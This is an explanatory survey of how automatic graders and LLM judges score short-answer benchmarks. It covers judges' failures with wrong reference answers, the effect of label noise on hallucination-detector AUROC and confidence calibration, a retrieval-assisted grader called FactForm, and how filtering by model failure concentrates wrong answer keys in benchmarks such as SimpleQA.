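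- Widely recognised aliases are acceptable.
- Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
- An answer may give less detail if it keeps the essential information.
- It may give more detail if nothing in it contradicts the question or the answer.
- Sharing many words with the reference is not enough.
- Irrelevant or inaccurate additions make an answer wrong.
- A correct answer counts even if it isn't on the list.

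PEDANTS, the grader built on these rules, first predicts the question type (such as who, when or how) and which rule applies. A final classifier then combines those predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves. Answers with the same F1 can therefore get different verdicts. "Joseph Biden" against "Joe Biden" and "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021" both score 0.5, but under the rules only the name is correct.

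The whole PEDANTS program takes up 5 MB and grades 10,000 answers in a minute on an ordinary processor. In 2024, GPT-4 needed 140 minutes and cost about $120 to grade the same number. The difference matters to anyone who grades answers thousands of times while training a model. GPT-4 was still the most reliable grader across Li and colleagues' eight datasets. PEDANTS was second best at ranking systems, matching the human annotators' order on four of the six datasets that allowed a comparison. However, the annotators worked from the same seven rules used to train PEDANTS, which may have favoured it.

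PEDANTS has a small vocabulary and can miss that "cold" and "chilly" are close in meaning. It also often fails to match "Feb, 2018" with "02/2018", and it never applied the seventh rule to any test answer. Li and colleagues take this last result as a sign that the rule is not useful, but in NQ-Open, one of their datasets, a fifth of the correct answers that EM rejected were unlisted answers to list-style questions. A more likely reason is that a 5 MB classifier cannot distinguish an unlisted correct answer from a wrong one.

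The study's hardest test was a set of 504 *Jeopardy!* answers with disputed rulings. One question asked for the third largest planet of its kind in the solar system. The reference answer was Neptune, and the contestant answered Uranus. The show's panel later accepted Uranus because it has the larger diameter, though Neptune has the greater mass. All seven graders tested, including GPT-4, judged the contestant's answer incorrectly.

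### Prompted judges and the EVOUNA dataset

A language model prompted to grade answers, like the two that Kamalloo and colleagues tested, needs no training examples. Researchers call such a model a judge.

Wang and colleagues built the EVOUNA dataset to compare judges with simpler graders. In April 2023 they collected answers from five systems (FiD, InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat) to about 3,000 NQ-Open questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They labelled the answers themselves, and a second person labelled 500 answers from each system on each benchmark. The judge was InstructGPT, which they call GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the labels on NQ-Open. Lexical matching means EM for FiD and containment for the others.

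| Grader | FiD | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| BERTScore | 75.1% | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| InstructGPT as judge | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| Second person | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

The judge did clearly better than lexical matching on FiD's short answers, about as well on the three other systems, and far worse on Bing Chat, whose answers contain much extra material. It accepted only 54.1% of Bing Chat's answers and ranked it last of the five systems.

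Wang and colleagues print two conflicting sets of human scores, which makes the human figure for Bing Chat uncertain. Their accuracy and F1 figures are consistent with the set that ranks Bing Chat first, at 79.9%. If that set is right, the judge rejected about 28 correct answers and accepted about 2 wrong ones out of every 100 from Bing Chat. Its sensitivity was then 65% and its specificity 88%, compared with 94% and 92% on FiD's answers.

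In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, the same model accepted too many of its own zero-shot answers. In EVOUNA it accepted too few, 59% where people accepted about 65%. The two studies used the same model and benchmark but different prompts, so the wording of the prompt probably has a large effect on whether a judge accepts too many answers or too few. When Wang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the judge's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but fell from 93.6% to 90.2% on FiD's.

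Newer judges still make mistakes. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used the open model Qwen3-32B as its judge, which agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, report 88.3% agreement on questions about Korean fire-safety law. Their judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it would understate a system's accuracy by about 10 points.

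One error in EVOUNA is different. For the question "Who was the first chief minister of West Bengal?", the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. The judge accepted a candidate answer that named a different man, Bidhan Chandra Roy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference.

### Thirteen judges with a wrong reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving judges deliberately wrong references. They took questions from NQ-Open, SciQ (school science), PopQA (facts about people and things) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds), and replaced each reference with a false one. A "random swap" used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, and a "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

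GPT-4o then wrote two candidate sentences, one stating the original answer and one the false answer. Thirteen judges graded both sentences, first with the original reference and then with the false one. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows the reference supplied, so a judge given the false reference should accept the false sentence and reject the true one.

The table shows random swaps on SciQ. "Think" marks models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

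| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the false answer that matches | Rejects the true answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
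| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

(The last two figures for Qwen-3-30B-think average 84.5%, slightly below the published 85.2%.)

When the reference is false, a judge that always followed it would score 100%, and a judge that graded purely by the facts would score 0%. GPT-4o scores 49.8% because it rejects nearly every answer. It rejects the false answer, apparently because that answer conflicts with its own knowledge, and the true answer because it contradicts the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think instead accepts most answers that agree with either the reference or its own knowledge.

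Further tests support the explanation that the judges' own beliefs interfere with their grading. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge presumably has weaker beliefs. That last result is reassuring for anyone updating an old answer key, because references about fast-changing facts are the most likely to need updating.

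Random swaps are much stranger than the errors in real answer keys. One named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate answer wrong even though it matched the reference. With plausible swaps, which are closer to a real annotator's mistake, GPT-4o lost 22 points on SciQ, compared with 49 for random swaps, and 13 points on NQ-Open.

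### Size made little difference, but GPT-5 barely failed

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at following the reference and that the failure is "a more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges". The first conclusion holds for the models that don't reason before replying. With the random swap on SciQ, Qwen-2.5 lost 42 points at 7 billion parameters, 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. Llama-3.1 did slightly better at the larger size, losing 41 points instead of 48.

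The second part doesn't fit their results for GPT-5, whose largest loss on any dataset, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points. Qwen-3-30B-think lost 13.8 points on SciQ and less everywhere else, while the non-reasoning version of the same size lost 49.3. Size did seem to help among the reasoning models, since Qwen-3-4B-think lost 40 points, though this compares only two models.

Prompting an older model to reason does not have the same effect. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss from random swaps on SciQ grew from 49 points to 66, because the extra reasoning gave it more opportunity to contradict the reference. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34 points. With the prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues used in 2023, the loss was 74 points.

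The problem affected most judges up to early 2025, whatever their size, but had nearly disappeared under a standard prompt with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Many published scores come from the older judges, of which GPT-4o was a popular choice.

### Judges struggle with questions they can't answer

A judge might manage without a reference if it knows the subject well enough. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on hard questions with long answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models, five of which also served as judges.

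The table shows the agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o's verdicts and the experts' verdicts. It has separate rows for questions that GPT-4o answered correctly and incorrectly when it was the candidate being graded.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

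Without an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance would produce on questions it couldn't answer itself. With a reference, it graded those questions well, with a kappa of 0.81. That figure has a wide margin of error, and kappa also depends on how many of the responses are correct, so GPT-4o isn't necessarily better at grading questions it gets wrong than questions it gets right. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more closely when given their answers than GPT-4o did without them.

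A benchmark for the best models cannot use a stronger model as the judge, because none exists. The questions that separate the best models from the rest are also the ones the judge is most likely to answer incorrectly itself.

An incorrect reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues introduced a mistake into the experts' answers and compared the results on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with the experts' original answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited answers. The judges mostly relied on the incorrect reference and rejected correct responses, though they occasionally detected the error and graded correctly.

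This result is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. A judge can easily detect that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy. It is much less likely to detect one wrong step in an accountant's worked answer, so it accepts the answer. Judges therefore resist obvious mistakes but tend to accept subtle ones, which are more likely to survive in a published answer key.

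### Should a judge overrule the reference?

Lee and colleagues treat every departure from the reference as a failure, and there are good reasons to do so. The people who run a benchmark choose its references, and two labs with different judges can compare their results only if both judges use the same reference answers. Facts also change after a judge's training ends, and some datasets contain deliberately false premises to test whether a model follows the text it receives.

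But real answer keys contain errors. NQ-Open, for example, gives "K'iche'" as Mexico's largest ethnic group. A judge that accepts "K'iche'" and rejects "Mestizos" counts as perfect under Lee and colleagues' measure, even though it has marked both answers wrongly.

Letting the judge overrule the reference answers gives more correct verdicts only if the judge is right more often than the references are. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 950 of them with correct references, and the judge answers 80% of questions correctly, whether or not the reference is correct. Always using the judge's answer would replace 190 correct references with wrong answers and fix 40 incorrect references. If the judge were 98% accurate, it would replace 19 correct references with wrong answers and fix 49 incorrect ones.

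GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so it should not overrule the professionals there. The case for letting it overrule references is stronger in school science, but most of the benefit is lost because GPT-4o tends to accept an answer only if it both matches the reference and seems correct to GPT-4o. When given plausible false references on SciQ, it rejected 40% of the answers that repeated the error but accepted only 6% of the true ones. A system that answered "Mestizos" would probably still lose its point, and the main effect would be that a system that answered "K'iche'" might lose one too.

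A benchmark's maintainers can have the judge grade strictly by the reference and separately flag any reference it rates as wrong for a person to review. In the invented example with the weaker judge, the person would check about 240 questions instead of 1,000. This review would miss any error that the judge shares with the reference.

Checking references also takes less work than writing new ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own answers, once confirmed by experts, worked nearly as well as references the experts wrote (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.69). Unchecked model-written references are risky. The researchers found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench questions.

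## Hallucination detectors and confidence rules chosen with faulty labels

A grading mistake usually takes a point from a system or gives it one it hasn't earned, but it does more damage when researchers treat the grades as correct in another experiment. This is common in work on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, generally without seeing the reference answer. To test the detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they usually determine this by running an automatic grader on a benchmark such as NQ-Open. If the grader marks correct answers wrong, a detector can score higher by flagging them.

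### AUROC and the Brier score

Researchers usually measure how well a detector ranks answers by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC as the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

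Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to three correct answers, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two wrong ones. It scores the wrong answer higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Now suppose the grader wrongly rejects the correct answer that scored 0.6. The AUROC rises to 1, although the detector hasn't changed. If the grader rejects the answer that scored 0.1 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

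Random mistakes are less harmful over many answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that flipping each label with probability p changes the AUROC to

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

The formula is exact when half of the answers are correct. With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the detectors stays the same. The ranking can change if the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the detectors' scores, such as answer length.

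The Brier score evaluates confidences, which are stated probabilities that an answer is correct. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Halving all of a model's confidences would change its Brier score but not its AUROC.

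### Detectors tested on ROUGE-L labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined the common practice of labelling an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. They used the F1 form of ROUGE-L, which penalises extra words as token F1 does. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), so any answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 and passes when the reference is "24 episodes".

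The researchers ran six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled every answer with both the ROUGE-L rule and a GPT-4o-mini judge. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, the ROUGE-L rule accepted 7.8% of its answers and the judge accepted 39.0%. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers the ROUGE-L rule rejected as hallucinations were correct.

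Some of the detectors compare several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (2024), measures how consistent the answers are in the model's internal representations. Perplexity needs only one answer and measures how improbable its words are under the model. The table shows the results for Mistral on NQ-Open.

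| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which is the result for perplexity. Its AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584, and the 45.9% is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. The result is no less serious for that, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over that baseline.

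With ROUGE-L labels, flagging the longest answers works better than any of the six detectors. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, so any detector that responds to length will match those labels. EigenScore and eRank both correlate strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89, depending on the model). Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. Four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

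The paper's conclusion overstates the results by describing steep drops across all methods. On Llama's answers, three of the six detectors, including semantic entropy, scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels. Llama's answers matched the references more often, so fewer false rejections distorted the result.

Length remains a decent detector even with judge labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. On Mistral, with five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, and only semantic entropy did better (0.732). On Llama, however, three detectors beat every measure of length. Santilli and colleagues, who used four models and four datasets, found that length was competitive under word-overlap labels but came last under judge labels. So the warning about elaborate detectors that do no better than a word count applies only to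 some models.

### The human check on the labels

Three people also judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Janiak and colleagues chose cases where the two labellings conflicted, to study where ROUGE-L goes wrong. Precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered wrong, was 0.736 for the judge and 0.401 for the ROUGE-L rule. These figures don't apply to NQ-Open as a whole, because the sample leaves out the many answers on which the labellings agree.

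The figures also don't fit that description of the sample. Both labellings reportedly flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, which is impossible if the two labellings disagreed on every answer. Either the sample included some answers on which they agreed, or the table contains a mistake.

Santilli and colleagues provide better evidence for preferring a language-model judge. They had four people label each of 450 answers and compared seven labelling methods with the human labels. Language-model judges agreed best, followed by the recall form of ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer of any length if it contains all the reference's words in order.

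### Judge labels depend on the prompt

A judge model used in place of ROUGE-L can have the same bias against long answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels on 900 answers. They first asked GPT-5.4, in effect, whether the reference supported everything in the answer. A short reference can't support a true extra detail, and GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the human annotator considered correct. Its agreement with the annotator was close to chance (a kappa of 0.021). When a second prompt told it not to penalise information merely because the reference lacked it, false rejections fell to 40 and kappa rose to 0.619. Kappa barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.693 and 0.706), so a developer can't tell from one judge how much the wording will matter for another.

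Researchers also disagree about how to label refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a new detector and uses judge labels because of the problems with ROUGE-L, groups refusals with correct answers. The choice can matter a lot, since Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt contained examples.

This freedom lets researchers make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable label rule for each detector to test this. A detector based on the least probable token in the answer ranked among the top three on 12.5% of datasets when labels were averaged over several judges, and on 50% when the most favourable rule was used. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the random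 variation, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer that the references omit.

Human labels can be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined disputed labels in SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had checked for unsupported statements. When two language models gave the same label and it differed from the original, new adjudicators chose the models' label 87% of the time. But the adjudicators could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

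### Choosing a confidence rule with EM labels

Faulty labels can also affect whether a deployed system answers. A language model can output an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and the system can withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. These confidences are often too high or too low, so developers try a few rules for adjusting them. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Developers then keep the rule with the lowest Brier score.

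*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests what happens when the labels come from exact match (EM). Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts). The researchers used 107 questions to fit the adjustments, 48 to choose a rule for each model on each dataset, and 90 for the test. They fixed every rule and prediction before people labelled the test answers. People judged 141 of those answers correct or wrong, and nearly all the rest were refusals.

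The chosen rules were 0.239 Brier points better than the models' raw confidence when scored with EM labels, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored with human labels on the same 141 answers. In a system that gives only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 81 more of the 115 correct answers than raw confidence would, but only 11 more of the 26 wrong ones.

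### The identity behind the reversal

A short calculation shows how a labelling mistake changes the comparison. Let rule A give an answer the confidence p and rule B give it q. With label ℓ, the difference between their squared gaps is

(p − ℓ)² − (q − ℓ)² = p² − q² − 2ℓ(p − q)

A negative value favours A. Write this once with the grader's label s and once with the human label Y, then subtract the second from the first. The terms p² − q² cancel, leaving the amount by which the grader shifts the comparison:

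shift = −2(p − q)(s − Y)

Averaging this over all the answers gives the exact shift in the Brier comparison.

The isotonic rule gave one correct answer in the test a confidence of 0.72, while the model's raw confidence was 1.00. EM rejected the answer because its wording differed from the reference.

| Label | Isotonic rule (0.72) | Raw confidence (1.00) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct (1) | 0.0784 | 0 | +0.0784 |
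| EM: wrong (0) | 0.5184 | 1 | −0.4816 |

The difference changes by −0.56, as the identity predicts: −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56. Raw confidence was better on this answer, but EM makes the isotonic rule look much better.

A mistake has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, each false rejection favours the rule that gave the answer lower confidence. EM rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones, so none of its mistakes favoured the rule that gave higher confidence. The total shift of 0.342 points means that the chosen rules gave those 48 answers, on average, 0.50 less confidence than the models did.

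The chosen rules gave such low confidence partly because the researchers had also used EM labels to fit them. If EM wrongly marks many of a model's most confident answers as incorrect, the fitted curve lowers the confidence of all such answers. The same kind of error in the labels used to choose a rule then makes the lowered confidence look right.

The same effect was weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 255 new questions. On 144 test answers, the rule chosen with EM labels scored 0.121 points better than raw confidence under EM but 0.017 points worse under human labels. The 95% interval for that loss runs from −0.031 to 0.060, so the repeat doesn't establish that choosing the rule with EM labels did harm. If the 32 refusals count as failures, the loss is 0.051 and the interval excludes zero.

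The smaller loss may be partly due to the researchers choosing a single rule for all the new questions. In the first experiment, they divided 48 questions among three datasets, which left only about 16 for choosing each rule if the split was even. Some of the original loss may therefore have come from having too little data to choose well. The identity holds either way, but the size of the loss in practice is uncertain.

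### FactForm looks up facts when the reference doesn't match

Feng and colleagues then designed a grader, FactForm, to remove the mistakes that all point one way. Their earlier tests showed where a grader needed help. When a judge with only the references graded 624 answers, it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. FactForm therefore generally trusts the reference when it matches an answer, and seeks other evidence when it doesn't. It works in four steps:

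1. A language model reads only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second call turns the passages found into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question. Neither call sees the answer, so the answer can't influence the evidence, and one note serves every answer to the same question.
2. A judge receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. It first records whether the answer commits to anything. No answer scores 0, and a choice of several candidates scores 0.25.
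3. The judge compares a single committed answer with the references. One that means the same, or is more specific and consistent, scores 1. Otherwise the note decides, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction. If the note is silent, a less specific answer scores 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. For an answer that differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge and can award 0.75 (correct), 0.5 (unsure) or 0 (incorrect).
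4. If the answer states something false about the very thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's overall estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

For example, TriviaQA's references give an outdated answer, Cleveland, for the largest city in Ohio. A judge that used only the references scored "Columbus" 0. FactForm found no match in the references, then checked the note and scored the answer 1.00.

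FactForm is much less useful when a wrong reference matches a wrong answer. The answer "Cleveland" would match at step 3 and score at least 0.90, unless the check for false statements at step 4 caught the mistake. Feng and colleagues accept this risk because such cases are rarer than correct answers marked wrong. They used answers from EVOUNA, which Wang and colleagues had labelled using the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled wrong are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are factually wrong.

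### Eight other graders on the same answers

To test FactForm on new data, Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, one per question. All the graders scored these answers before people labelled 400 of them. The 400 were all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three reference-based judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 998. People judged 384 of the 400 correct or wrong.

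In the table, false acceptance is the average score for wrong answers, and false rejection is 1 minus the average score for correct answers. Balanced error is the mean of the two. All language-model graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced error | AUROC | Errs mainly by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 | rejecting |
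| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 | rejecting |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 | rejecting |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 | accepting |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 | accepting |
| Five-point judge | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 | rejecting |
| Judge scoring from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 | rejecting |
| Correct-or-wrong judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 | rejecting |
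| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 | both about equally |

FactForm's balanced error is 0.035 lower than the best rival's (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050). BEM and PEDANTS, the two small trained graders, accept far too many wrong answers. The three judges accept few wrong answers but reject about twice as many correct ones as FactForm. The correct-or-wrong judge accepts fewer wrong answers than FactForm, so it may suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers.

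The sample favours FactForm somewhat. EVOUNA marks half of the 998 answers as wrong, a larger share than most of these systems normally produce, and FactForm's whole advantage comes from those answers. Its balanced error on them is 0.156, against 0.316 or more for the judges. On answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the correct-or-wrong judge has a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244.

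The retrieved facts account for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still below every judge's. Giving the note to the three judges lowered their errors to between 0.095 and 0.097. So developers who don't want to adopt the form can get about half the benefit by adding the note to an ordinary judge.

### Costs and limits

FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, and a reference-based judge cost $0.0008. The extra cost is hard to justify where the references are complete and current. In the first experiment's answers, a judge that marked answers correct or wrong using only the references made fewer errors than FactForm (0.046 against 0.069).

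The note can also be wrong or misleading. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale. The answer is 8, but according to the note a gale spans forces 8 and 9, and FactForm gave "9" a score of 0.98. It can also be too literal, as when it rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps. The test covered only short factual answers in English and used only Wikipedia as evidence.

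It is also unclear whether better grading leads to better confidence rules. Selecting by FactForm's scores gave the best rule in both earlier experiments, but Feng and colleagues had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the 998 new answers, Platt scaling was slightly better when measured with human labels. Selecting by the scores of FactForm or six of the eight other graders gave isotonic regression, which was only 0.002 Brier points worse. Selecting by EM or token F1 gave a constant confidence, which was 0.042 worse. On this evidence, moving away from EM and token F1 matters more than choosing FactForm over an ordinary judge.

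FactForm's lower balanced error may also depend on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the labelled answers that every language-model grader scored, compared with 0.050 or 0.051 for the three ordinary judges. Those differences could be due to chance, and the comparison excludes many of the harder answers because Terra declined to score them with the ordinary prompts. FactForm still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.982.

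## Wrong answer keys in SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models did too well on benchmarks like NQ-Open for the scores to separate them. Developers responded by testing new questions on current models and keeping the ones the models got wrong. OpenAI built SimpleQA this way in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI did the same with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025. But models are also marked wrong on easy questions with wrong reference answers, so this method keeps those questions along with the hard ones.

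### How a failure filter collects errors

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of them (5%) with wrong references. Models always "miss" these 50, because a correct answer doesn't match the reference. They also miss 190 (20%) of the 950 sound questions. If the developers keep only the missed questions, 50 of the remaining 240 have wrong references. The filtering alone has raised the share of wrong references from 5% to 21%.

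In general, let π be the share of candidates with wrong references, c the share of those that models miss, and m the share of sound questions that models miss. After filtering, the share of wrong references is

π × c / (π × c + (1 − π) × m)

The better the models, the worse the problem gets, because m falls while c stays high. With π = 5% and c = 100%, the formula gives:

| Sound questions that models miss | Wrong references after filtering |
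|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

A model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference, so the assumption that models always miss a question with a wrong reference is too strong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on images, where c can be calculated. People have relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark for naming the object in a photo. By the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. One standard image classifier misses a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. These figures imply that it misses about 63% of the wrongly labelled images (c) and 20% of the correctly labelled ones. Although c is well below 100%, wrong labels are still more than twice as common among the missed images as among all images.

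A stricter filter leaves a larger share of wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers get wrong, 61% have wrong labels. Guo also tested 36 other models on the images that at least 50 of the 66 missed. These models scored 22% on the whole set and 44% on the images whose labels both relabellings had confirmed, so the set was still hard, but much less so than the first score suggested.

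Text benchmarks seem to behave the same way. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Experts found a defective reference query for 7.5% of the questions on which the automatic test had not rejected any model's answer. Where the test had rejected answers, the figure was 54.8% if an AI audit had flagged the reference as suspect and 20.0% if it had not.

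The enrichment isn't inevitable. ImageNet-A contains photos that a classifier got wrong and that people then picked out as clear. An annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet itself. The sample had only 140 images that the annotator could decide, but the result suggests that careful human selection after the filter can undo much of the harm.

### Earlier audits looked for errors among the failures

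Auditors have used the same effect to find errors. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten test sets and showed that label errors can change which model scores highest. Northcutt had also helped develop a method that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. Gema and colleagues later re-annotated part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, as MMLU-Redux. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models questions from fifteen older benchmarks and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong references and removed badly written questions to produce "platinum" benchmarks. They put the error rate at 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faults in the benchmark caused more than half of the models'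 apparent failures. Other failures were real. For example, one question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee. A developer who blames every remaining miss on the answer key will overlook such mistakes.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote them. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change with time, which rules out many of the problems in NQ-Open. The trainer supplied the answer and a web page supporting it, then looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the trainer had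 to write a new question.

This rule rewarded mistakes. While a trainer who wrote an easy question and answered it correctly had to start again, a trainer who misread the source could get the same question accepted because the models disagreed with the wrong reference answer.

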